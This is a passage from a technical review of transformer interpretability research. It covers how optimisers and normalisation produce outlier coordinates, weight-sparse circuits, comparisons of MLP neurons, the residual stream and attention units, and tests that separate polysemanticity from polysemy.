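| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | 26.7 | 381 |

RMSProp also produces outliers and, like Adam, divides each weight's update by a running average of its gradient's size. SGD with momentum reached the best perplexity in the table with almost no outliers, so a lack of outliers is not just a sign of poor training.

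Kaul and colleagues designed an optimiser, OrthoAdam, that rotates the gradient, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated basis, and rotates the step back, as in the last row of the worked example. Each set of weights has its own random rotation, fixed throughout training. OrthoAdam still gives each set a favoured basis, but the layers no longer share one, much as in the model with separate rotations.

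In the last row of the optimiser table, where the normalisation has one gain per coordinate, as in Llama, OrthoAdam left more outliers than Adam did. Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers the primary contributor to outliers, but replacing the optimiser was enough only when the normalisation also treated all coordinates alike.

All the models in that table also used a modified attention formula, softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than one:

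$$A_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. A head with nothing useful to read can then attend to nothing, instead of putting its attention on the first token. This matters because the first token often has the most extreme activations. In longer runs of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone lowered kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 on the first. In a Llama 2 model of similar size, OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis on later tokens at 170, while OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together lowered it to 6.9.

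### Normalisation again

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) also found outliers with every type of normalisation they tried. The version with no learned gains had the highest kurtosis. But when they removed the normalisation layers from the stream, kurtosis fell sharply, even with Adam. To keep training stable without those layers, they scaled down what each layer adds and normalised the queries and keys. At 7 billion parameters, this design matched the ordinary model's loss.

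Changing the type of normalisation therefore isn't enough to prevent outliers. He and colleagues conclude that the extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately. Weakening either one helps reduce them. SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated basis learned from the gradients, greatly reduced kurtosis in models with ordinary normalisation. So did raising Adam's ε in many of their tests. When ε is much larger than $\sqrt{v_i}$, Adam divides every weight's average gradient by nearly the same number and behaves much like gradient descent with momentum. At 7 billion parameters, however, the larger ε slowed training considerably.

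He and colleagues also found that the vectors for different tokens were most alike in the layers with the highest kurtosis. In one layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 and the average similarity between vectors peaked above 0.8. A coordinate that is very large on every token would produce this pattern.

### Muon and outlier-free training

Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole matrices of weights. Any matrix of averaged gradients splits into a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation, $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ (the outer factors may also include reflections). Muon drops the rescaling Σ and uses $UV^\top$ as its step. Rotating the residual stream multiplies $G$ on one side, for example to $QG$, and the step becomes

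$$QG = (QU)\,\Sigma V^\top \;\mapsto\; QUV^\top$$

This is the original step, rotated, so Muon favours no coordinates of the stream.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) wanted to store models with only four bits per number, which is hard when a few values are enormous. They combined Muon with two other changes: a normalisation with a single gain, and learned matrices after the embedding and before the unembedding. They kept Adam for the embeddings to save time, and the matrices spread out any outliers that Adam creates there.

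In 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, Adam gave an excess kurtosis of 1,819 and the full recipe gave 0.04. Using Muon for every weight, without the other changes, gave 361. Three partial versions of the recipe, all with Adam for the embeddings, gave values from 67 to 1,575. *Survey of Optimizers*, a 2026 review, rightly cautions that the optimiser's effect must be separated from the architecture's. At full precision, the model with the full recipe averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks and the Adam model averaged 41.5, so the outliers do not seem necessary for performance. A longer run on a trillion tokens also had no outliers.

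The studies define kurtosis differently, so the figures below are comparable only within a row. He et al. average each coordinate's size over many inputs before comparing coordinates, so their kurtosis has a minimum of 1.

| Change in training | Model | Before | After | Value without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotations around each layer | 200M | far above 3 | about 3 | 3 |
| Adam to SGD with momentum | 12M | over 100 | about 0 | 0 |
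| Adam to OrthoAdam, plus softmax-1 | GPT-2, 1.4B, later tokens | 352 | 3.0 | 3 |
| AdamW (a common form of Adam) to SOAP | OPT, 125M | 61.4 | 5.1 | 1 |
| Normalisation removed, AdamW kept | 7B | over 600 | under 10 | 1 |
| Adam to Muon on every weight | 1.4B | 1,819 | 361 | 0 |
| Full Outlier-Safe recipe | 1.4B | 1,819 | 0.04 | 0 |

### Models trained with other optimisers

Developers of several large models no longer rely on Adam alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as trained with Muon, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds Kimi K2, which was trained with a variant of Muon. Pythia was trained with Adam, so findings about its outlier dimensions may not apply to these models.

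But a model described as trained with Muon can still have outliers in its residual stream. Developers usually keep Adam for the embeddings, and the partial recipes show how many outliers can remain when they do. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) found that the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one was lowest with Muon, but that higher learning rates raised it for every optimiser.

Switching optimisers late probably does little. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) used Muon only to refine existing models. Their activation kurtosis differed slightly from that of models refined with Adam, and it was lower on only four of eight benchmarks. This fits the equation for gradient descent, under which later training has no tendency to undo an existing alignment.

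### Large coordinates and meaningful ones

These experiments explain why some coordinates are large, but they provide much less evidence about whether ordinary coordinates represent concepts. One huge coordinate is enough to give a vector very high kurtosis, even if all the others are as arbitrary as those of a random basis.

A kurtosis of 3 also does not prove that the basis is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the features were normally distributed, each coordinate could carry one feature and the kurtosis would still be 3. They consider this unlikely because they expect most features to be rare.

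Rotating a finished model can also remove the outliers without changing what the model computes. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) did this with several models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. If an outlier dimension favoured common words before the rotation, the model keeps that bias afterwards, but along a direction spread over many coordinates. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates correspond to no meaningful feature of the input, since the same ones are large on every text. This is compatible with the ablations by Macocco and colleagues, because a nearly constant bias can improve predictions without representing anything about a particular text.

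We lack a comparison of how well single coordinates detect concepts in models trained with and without Adam. If Adam also aligns ordinary features with the coordinates, the best coordinates should detect concepts better than random directions in the Adam model and lose that advantage under SGD or the full Outlier-Safe recipe. Park and colleagues have released models trained with Adam and models trained without it.

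### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed training to make single units easier to understand. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each optimiser step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, including the queries, keys and values.

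Both constraints favour the stored coordinates. Suppose a neuron reads two residual coordinates with weights (5, 0). After the rotation from the earlier examples, the weights that preserve its input are (3, −4), so one connection has become two. A model with a strict limit on connections can't add connections like this in every matrix. Setting small activations to zero also treats each coordinate separately, which removes the freedom to mix coordinates within a head's value vectors. So we have the same kind of reason to treat a value channel (one coordinate of a value vector) as a natural unit as we do for an MLP neuron.

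Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. Averaged across tasks, these circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in a dense model (one without the limit on weights) with the same pretraining loss.

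In the circuit for quotation marks, the first MLP layer writes to two residual channels. One is positive after either kind of opening quotation mark. The other is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. A later attention head uses the first channel as a key to find the opening mark and the second as a value to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 units and nine connections.

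Another circuit counts brackets. One value channel is active on opening brackets, and its head averages this channel over the text so far. The head writes the average to residual channel 1249, whose magnitude tracks how deeply the current list is nested. A second head compares that magnitude with a threshold and writes to channel 1079 only inside nested lists, which makes the model more likely to output a double closing bracket. Because the first head takes an average, this description predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors. The model did start closing nested lists wrongly as they got longer, and so did similarly capable dense models.

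These are much better examples of meaningful coordinates than outlier dimensions are, because the channels distinguish one input from another and Gao and colleagues tested their roles by intervening on them. But a unit with a clear role in one task may also have other roles. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine. Some of its units kept a single meaning across the whole training distribution, and others did not. In harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity.

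In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ran a broader test on single weights in MLP layers. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write rules for when the removal affects predictions. To pass, a rule had to cover at most half of all tokens. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25 per cent. On new text, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed. The figure was 9.6 per cent for a sparse model trained on simple stories, and 1.5 per cent for a dense model with the same architecture and training data. Sparsity evidently helps, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that works. The test also covers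 only when a weight matters, not what it does, and it leaves out attention.

In Gao and colleagues' models, the kurtosis of the residual stream rises as the weights become sparser. High kurtosis can therefore occur with coordinates that have specific meanings, as well as with coordinates that are large on almost every input. Adam is unlikely to be the main cause of the high kurtosis here. Gao and colleagues used a version of Adam, but they set ε to 0.1 instead of a common default of 10⁻⁸, which should greatly weaken its separate scaling of each weight's updates.

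Making the weights sparser while keeping the model's total size fixed raises its loss. Larger models improve this trade-off, but sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect this method to produce a frontier model.

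They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps between their residual streams. One channel in the sparse model encodes the type of quotation mark. When they changed that channel and mapped the change into the dense model, it became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The dense model uses related information, but the map turns the sparse model's channel into a direction in the dense model that need not line up with any single coordinate.

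## Studies that apply one measure to several components

Most of the studies so far tested one component, each with a different method, so differences between their results may come from the method rather than the component. Researchers often chose the component based on what they expected to find. Gurnee and colleagues probed only MLP activations because they saw no reason for concepts to line up with residual coordinates, so their results cannot confirm that expectation. Nalagatla and colleagues used sign patterns to score several places in the model, but their measure may work about equally well in any basis. A few other studies also apply one measure to several components.

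### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues asked how many units a model needs in each component to choose the correct verb form. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent", which should be followed by "is", and "The parents", which should be followed by "are". Harder templates put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have" rather than "has". For each of four templates, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

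The basic quantity is $m$, the model's score (logit) for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they left its units alone and set all other units at the same place to their average activations. They then calculated two numbers:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

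$M$ is the full model, ∅ is the model with every unit at that place ablated, and $\overline{C}$ is the set of units at that place outside the circuit. Suppose $m$ is 4 in the full model and 0 with every unit ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9, and if the remaining units alone give 0.4, its completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite its name, completeness should be low, because a low value means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

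Arora and colleagues first ranked the units with integrated gradients. This method moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other, and measures the slope of $m$ at each step. The unit's score is the average slope times the total change in its activation, and the highest-scoring units form the circuit. A unit that matters at two token positions counts twice.

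Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, because keeping one neuron's contribution takes one unit before the output matrix and up to 4,096 after it.

The places also differ in how many units they offer and in where the high-scoring ones are. (The counts are widths multiplied by 32 layers.)

| Place | Raw coordinates per token position | SAE features per token position | Layers with the highest-scoring coordinates |
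|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | 458,752 | not tested | spread through the model |
| MLP outputs | 131,072 | 1,048,576 | mostly the last two |
| Attention outputs | 131,072 | 1,048,576 | a few layers, in no clear order |
| Residual stream | 131,072 | 1,048,576 | somewhat towards the end |

Arora and colleagues plot curves for attention outputs and the residual stream but give a factor only for MLP outputs. MLP activations are still clearly the sparsest option. They needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives even when the researchers chose units from single sentences instead of pairs, and they remained the sparsest when ablation set units to zero instead of their average. They also had the widest spread of scores, with more units far above the rest, so a short list of units captures more of the total effect.

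They repeated the comparison in Gemma 2 2B and 9B for MLP activations, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but not for attention outputs. In the 2B model, circuits in MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits in MLP outputs. If the gains in Gemma 2's extra normalisation differ much, they privilege the stored coordinates of MLP outputs, and the result then suggests that a privileged basis is not enough to concentrate a behaviour in a few coordinates.

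A second ranking method, RelP, reduced the Llama circuit to about 200 MLP neurons, or 0.04 per cent of the neurons at a single token position, with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also closed the remaining gap between MLP neurons and SAE features, even though the SAE circuits had the advantage of being able to include the SAE's whole reconstruction error, a vector of 4,096 numbers, as one unit.

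However, a mechanism with few neurons can still be complex. Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent.

### Reasons for caution about circuit size

Before assigning scores, RelP simplifies the model by holding fixed each head's attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and part of the SiLU gate. Its scores therefore leave out any effect a unit has by changing where later heads attend, so RelP could miss important units at any of the four places. But the factor of 100 came from integrated gradients, which freezes nothing. Arora and colleagues also tested the RelP circuits on the original model, where a missing unit would have lowered faithfulness. Freezing attention can therefore make a circuit larger than necessary, but it cannot inflate the circuit's measured faithfulness.

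The number of units doesn't explain the factor of 100 either. A Llama layer has 3.5 times as many MLP activations as MLP outputs, so the factor grows to 350 when measured as a share of the available units.

The residual stream has a more serious disadvantage, because the same information can be counted at many layers. Suppose coordinate 7 stores whether the subject is singular or plural from layer 5 to layer 25. Replacing that coordinate with its average after any one of those layers erases the information, so the circuit has to include the coordinate about 20 times, but the neuron that wrote the information only once. Circuits in the residual stream could therefore be much larger than MLP circuits even if every concept had its own coordinate. Comparing one layer at a time would avoid this repeated counting.

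The ablations also leave different parts of the model working. Ablating MLP neurons leaves the attention layers intact, so they can still carry the subject's number to the verb's position. When attention outputs are ablated instead, the MLPs still work, but information moves between positions only through the units in the circuit. The 200 neurons are thus only the MLPs' part of the agreement mechanism.

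Agreement may also be a task that favours MLPs. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes a single search over attention outputs and MLP outputs, both read after the output matrix. The top 1 per cent of units for agreement were mainly in the MLP outputs. Three other kinds of grammar relied mainly on attention outputs: words such as "ever" that need a negative context, pronouns such as "himself" that need a matching noun, and questions in which "what" stands for a missing object. These often link distant words, which is a function of attention. Comparing circuits on such sentences could narrow the gap between MLPs and attention outputs, or even reverse it.

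Arora and colleagues did not repeat the comparison after a random rotation. Rotating the MLP outputs would show whether their original coordinates are better than arbitrary ones. Rotating the MLP activations would show how much of the advantage comes from individual neurons and how much from the activations' location in the network.

### From circuits to descriptions

We can't tell from a circuit's small size whether its members have clear meanings. Arora and colleagues examined this in a case study where they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, and then to Austin.

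RelP picked out 257 neurons. Using the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, the researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states.

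One neuron in layer 23 was described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing its activation alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that single MLP neurons can have an understandable causal role. But the researchers chose 23 neurons, 9 per cent of the circuit, because their descriptions made sense. They had also removed 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many positions, much like the outlier dimensions of the residual stream.

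A study of addition shows how a description can miss what a neuron does. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found neurons whose influence depended on the last digit of the answer. One neuron separated sums ending in 7 from the others with an AUC of 0.99. Its description mentions years, such as 2017 and 1797, in texts about U.S. presidents. Both years end in 7, so the neuron may well have a single role, covering both years and sums, that the description missed.

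In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) followed up this work by comparing MLP neurons with the features of transcoders, sparse networks that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They tested how easily one could tell apart the texts that activate different units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of activations. A comparison between components would therefore need to use the same part of the activation range for each.

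They also looked for 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons they selected separated each phrase from other text with an average AUC of 0.988. Despite this high AUC, the text that activated a neuron most strongly almost never contained its phrase. For transcoder features, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases. For single neurons in Gemma 4 26B, which has many more neurons because it divides its MLPs among "experts", the figure was 20.1 per cent. A high AUC elsewhere in the model would also need to be checked against the most strongly activating text.

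Many transcoder features were copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most models, features whose input and output weights both closely matched one neuron accounted for around half or more of all feature activations. Such features were much rarer in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues had inferred the most superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that SAE features in the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet did not correlate strongly with any single residual coordinate. The two studies measured similarity differently, but the difference in their results is what one would expect if MLP neurons are natural units and most residual coordinates are not.

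### Shared words and shared meanings

A unit that responds to "bank" in texts about loans and rivers may combine two unrelated concepts, or it may only detect the word "bank". Tests of polysemanticity can confuse these possibilities. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated them using four kinds of sentence pairs. They recorded the MLP activations at the target word in each sentence and measured how similar the two vectors were. The similarities below are invented to show how the measure works.

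| Pair | Example | What the pair shares | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word, same sense | "bank" (lender) in two sentences | form and meaning | 0.5 |
| Same word, different sense | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) | form | 0.4 |
| Synonyms | "bank" (lender) and "lender" | meaning | 0.2 |
| Unrelated words | "bank" and "kitchen" | neither | 0.1 |

Their lexical ratio compares the two middle rows and divides the difference by the full range:

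$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{same word, different sense} - \text{synonyms}}{\text{same word, same sense} - \text{unrelated}} = \frac{0.4-0.2}{0.5-0.1} = 0.5$$

In this example, sharing a form adds $F = 0.3$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $S = 0.1$. If these contributions simply add up, the ratio is $(F-S)/(F+S) = 0.5$, which means that form counts three times as much as meaning. A ratio of zero would mean that they count equally.

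Ait Hou and Hwa used 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses, taken from texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They had synonyms for 251 of these words. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two senses of one word produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which means that form counted more than six times as much as meaning in the first layer and less than twice as much in the last.

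In LLaMA 2 70B, the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for two senses of a word and 0.076 for synonyms, with a ratio of 0.45. As a rough estimate, form then counts about 2.6 times as much as meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the departure from simple addition was below 0.04 in every model, which they call small. But the full range in LLaMA 2 70B is only about 0.09, so a departure of that size could matter substantially.

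They also argue that the effect is not merely inherited from the embeddings, where the ratio is already between 0.71 and 0.89. The evidence for this is thin, because the ratio in the MLPs exceeded that of the embeddings only in the first layer, and not at all in the two bidirectional models, BERT and ELECTRA. In GPT-2 the ratio was 0.735, against 0.713 for the embeddings. A simpler account is that the model starts from the identity of the word and gradually adds its meaning in context.

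Ait Hou and Hwa applied a standard polysemanticity score to their sentences and found that about 57 per cent of the input pairs that activated the neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word form. But their correction, which they describe as conservative, reclassified only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2. Shared words also can't explain the "social security" neurons, whose other triggers were unrelated phrases. The fourth claim about MLP neurons, that many respond to unrelated things, is therefore weaker than some tests suggest but still holds.

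### The same confound in attention and the residual stream

Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the analysis on attention, concatenating the outputs of all heads in a layer into one vector. The four kinds of pairs ranked in the same order at every layer of every model, with ratios comparable to those of the MLPs in early layers. Researchers who count the triggers of attention coordinates will therefore face the same problem, and should check whether the triggers share a word before calling a coordinate polysemantic.

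This is weaker evidence about individual coordinates because the ratio uses cosine similarity, which stays the same when the vectors are rotated. The ratio would therefore be identical in a basis where every coordinate responded to different things. For MLP activations, Ait Hou and Hwa found the same order with a second measure that does depend on the basis, the overlap between the sets of active neurons. But they define "active" loosely, as above the median for the sentence, so half of all neurons are always active.

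Other changes of basis can alter the cosines of head outputs without changing what the model computes. In the earlier example of a head with two coordinates, mixing the coordinates raises the cosine between the value vectors of "France" and "capital" from 0 to 0.71. The exact ratios for attention therefore mean little, but the order of the four pairs recurs in separately trained models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights.

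Ait Hou and Hwa did not measure the ratio on raw residual coordinates. They reason that the stream must show the same effect because it adds up the attention and MLP outputs. A more direct reason is that the stream also contains the embedding, which is the same for every sense of a word. The effect could still be weaker in the stream. In Nalagatla's tests, the signs of residual coordinates distinguished "train" the vehicle from "train" the verb.

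They tested SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 and Pythia 410M. A feature counted as sense-blind if it was active to a similar degree for both senses of a word. Depending on the layer, 18 to 36 per cent of the features active for a word were sense-blind. In the first layer of GPT-2, for example, an average of 33.6 features were active for a word, and 10.4 of them were sense-blind. An SAE with four times as many features gave nearly the same shares.

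Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that these features represent word forms and not concepts. Some probably do, but others may represent a meaning that both senses share. For example, a feature for nouns should respond equally to a bank that lends money and a bank beside a river. Their main example is a feature that was sense-blind for 232 different words and active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it is too common to identify any particular word. The range of 18 to 36 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of features that track word forms.

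Ait Hou and Hwa compared each word with its synonyms and found that much of the word-form signal in MLP activations lies in a few directions. Removing 20 of these directions lowered the ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia 1B. With 50 removed, synonyms became more similar to each other than two senses of one word were. The changes they list for the two kinds of pairs would widen the gap, so the signs are probably reversed. The same correction could be applied to attention outputs or residual vectors, since it works with directions and doesn't need the coordinates to mean anything.

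### Swapping one fact at a time

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested raw coordinates in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by replacing only the part of a vector thought to hold one fact and checking the model's answers. For example, if a prompt asks about Paris, the researcher runs the model on a text about Tokyo, copies over the part of the vector that supposedly holds the country, and lets the model finish the original prompt. The answer should change to Japan if the prompt asks for the country, but remain French if it asks for the language. The score is the share of answers that match the predictions.

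The benchmark compares several ways of choosing that part. One learns a mask that selects some of the stored coordinates. Two others apply the same kind of mask to principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) or to SAE features. The fourth, distributed alignment search, uses labelled examples to learn new directions. The simplest replaces the whole vector. These are the results for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

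| Fact to replace | Learned directions | Raw coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Position of the right option, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
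| Position of the right option, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Raw coordinates beat SAE features and lost to learned directions in every row. Mueller and colleagues summarize this as SAE features being no better than "neurons", but they use that word for any dimension of a hidden vector. The coordinates here come from the residual stream, and this part of the benchmark did not test MLP activations.

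The success of raw coordinates is weak evidence about individual coordinates. Mueller and colleagues did not penalize mask size, so the mask could select hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A large set of coordinates, like a large set of signs, can encode a fact that no single member encodes.

The comparison with principal components is more informative because they amount to a rotation of the stored coordinates. The stored coordinates had the higher average in five of the six rows, which is weak evidence of some alignment with the stored coordinates. But principal components are not a random rotation, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples were too few to estimate them well for the simple questions.

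For attention, the benchmark has one task and one model, GPT-2 small. The model reads sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Four heads help by making the repeated name less likely. Mueller and colleagues tried to separate two signals in these heads' outputs: where the repeated name first appeared, and which name it was. The score here is the mean squared error in predicting the difference between the two names' logits, so lower is better.

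| Method | Position of the name | Identity of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Raw coordinates | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

Selecting coordinates within a head worked better than swapping whole heads, but the stored coordinates and the principal components performed almost equally well, as we would expect from the symmetry of head outputs. All the errors are large, however. A mean squared error of 2.2 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5, while the predicted values range only from −2.7 to 2.8. The test did not include SAE features, and its errors cannot be compared with the percentages for the residual stream, so the benchmark does not show whether head outputs or the residual stream have more meaningful coordinates.

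*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark that used non-linear methods improved substantially on the results from learned directions.

### A rotation test of hidden states

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the control that most of these studies lack. They recorded the hidden states of 12 language models on 627 sentences. In a transformer, these are the residual stream after each layer. For each coordinate in one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate in another and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. Then they randomly rotated one model's vectors and did the same again.

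The average correlation was 0.27 with the stored coordinates and 0.25 after rotation. The difference is small, but rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 pairs of models. It also weakened the match with grammatical and semantic properties of the text, and with recordings of human brain activity. The best rotation the researchers could find did better than the stored coordinates, so they call the coordinates "partially canonical". Two copies of Pythia 160M with different random seeds reached 0.30. That is far from a one-to-one match, so it is compatible with McCann's finding that such copies don't share a list of coordinates.

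A few outlier dimensions could produce part of this difference. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a variance of 10,000 and the rest have a variance of 1. After a random rotation, that coordinate accounts for about 93 per cent of the variance of a typical axis, so nearly all the axes mostly reflect it and match other models' coordinates less well. The stored basis would then score higher than the rotated one even if the other 767 coordinates were arbitrary. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before the rotation would remove this advantage.

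## Attention heads and attention outputs

An attention layer has no obvious counterpart to an MLP neuron. The architecture keeps heads separate, but each head in Llama outputs 128 numbers, while a neuron outputs one. A single coordinate of a head's output is one number with a fixed output vector, like a neuron, but the basis is arbitrary. The remaining option is to train a second network to find better units. Coverage and polysemanticity both depend on which of these units we count.

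### Whole heads

No change of basis can mix one head with another, so a head is a definite unit. It is also much bigger than a neuron. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. A neuron can add only multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream, while a head in this model can add any linear combination of 64 fixed vectors. We should therefore expect a head to do more kinds of things than a neuron.

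An early example came from a model with four attention layers and no MLPs. In some contexts, one of its heads attended to the last few tokens. In others it acted as an induction head, attending to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, which helps the model predict "Potter" after a second "Harry". In code, it often attended from one indentation to a larger one. To test whether the model used these behaviours, researchers forced the head to attend only to the marker at the start of the text. The accuracy of the model's top prediction fell from 93 to 25 per cent on induction prompts, from 100 to 4 per cent on indentation prompts, and from 100 to 80 per cent on previous-token prompts.

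Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined every head in GPT-2 small. For each layer, they stacked the head outputs end to end, before the output matrix, and trained an SAE on the result. The direction of feature $i$ then splits into 12 slices of 64 numbers, one for each head, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

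$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

They inspected the ten features with the highest scores for each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. They infer from this that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two different jobs.

Kissane and colleagues also checked one head without using an SAE. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and completes the random-looking characters at the end of web links. They wrote texts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, removing 10.2 increased the prediction error more than removing any other head. This is good evidence that 10.2 performs both tasks, but nobody has run the same check on the other 129 heads in the 90 per cent.

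Ten features per head is thin evidence, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the 14 heads may have further roles, because a role that is much more prominent than the others can fill all ten places. A head that seems to have several roles may also have only one, because ten features may be too few to reveal what its features have in common. For example, an induction head might have one feature for "'board' comes next" and another for "'you' comes next", which look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know about induction. The researchers found hundreds of features of this kind across their models.

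The scores also depend on how each head's scale is divided between its value and output matrices. Suppose a feature has slices of length 0.6 for one head and 0.8 for another, giving scores of 0.43 and 0.57. Doubling the first head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But an SAE that found the same feature would now have slices in the ratio 1.2 to 0.8, and the scores would be 0.60 and 0.40. Multiplying each slice by its head's output matrix before measuring its length would fix this.

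Ablating a head on its own may not reveal its role. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two components do the same job, removing either one may have little effect.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, focusing on an early-layer head that earlier work had linked to measuring the length of lines. The head attends from one line break to a previous one, but also between the two parts of a year (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and between the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". On the token pairs where the head's output was largest, its queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for these behaviours along the first few principal components.

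These three behaviours cover most of the examples the researchers looked at. But the researchers picked this head because its behaviours separated cleanly, so we can learn little from it about how common such heads are. Even for this head, a description of the behaviour was incomplete. Only by trying each year in turn did the researchers discover that the head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 and not for later ones.

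### Where a head reads and what it copies

A neuron reads only one position, but a head determines which positions to read and then copies information from them. Either step can be uniform while the other varies.

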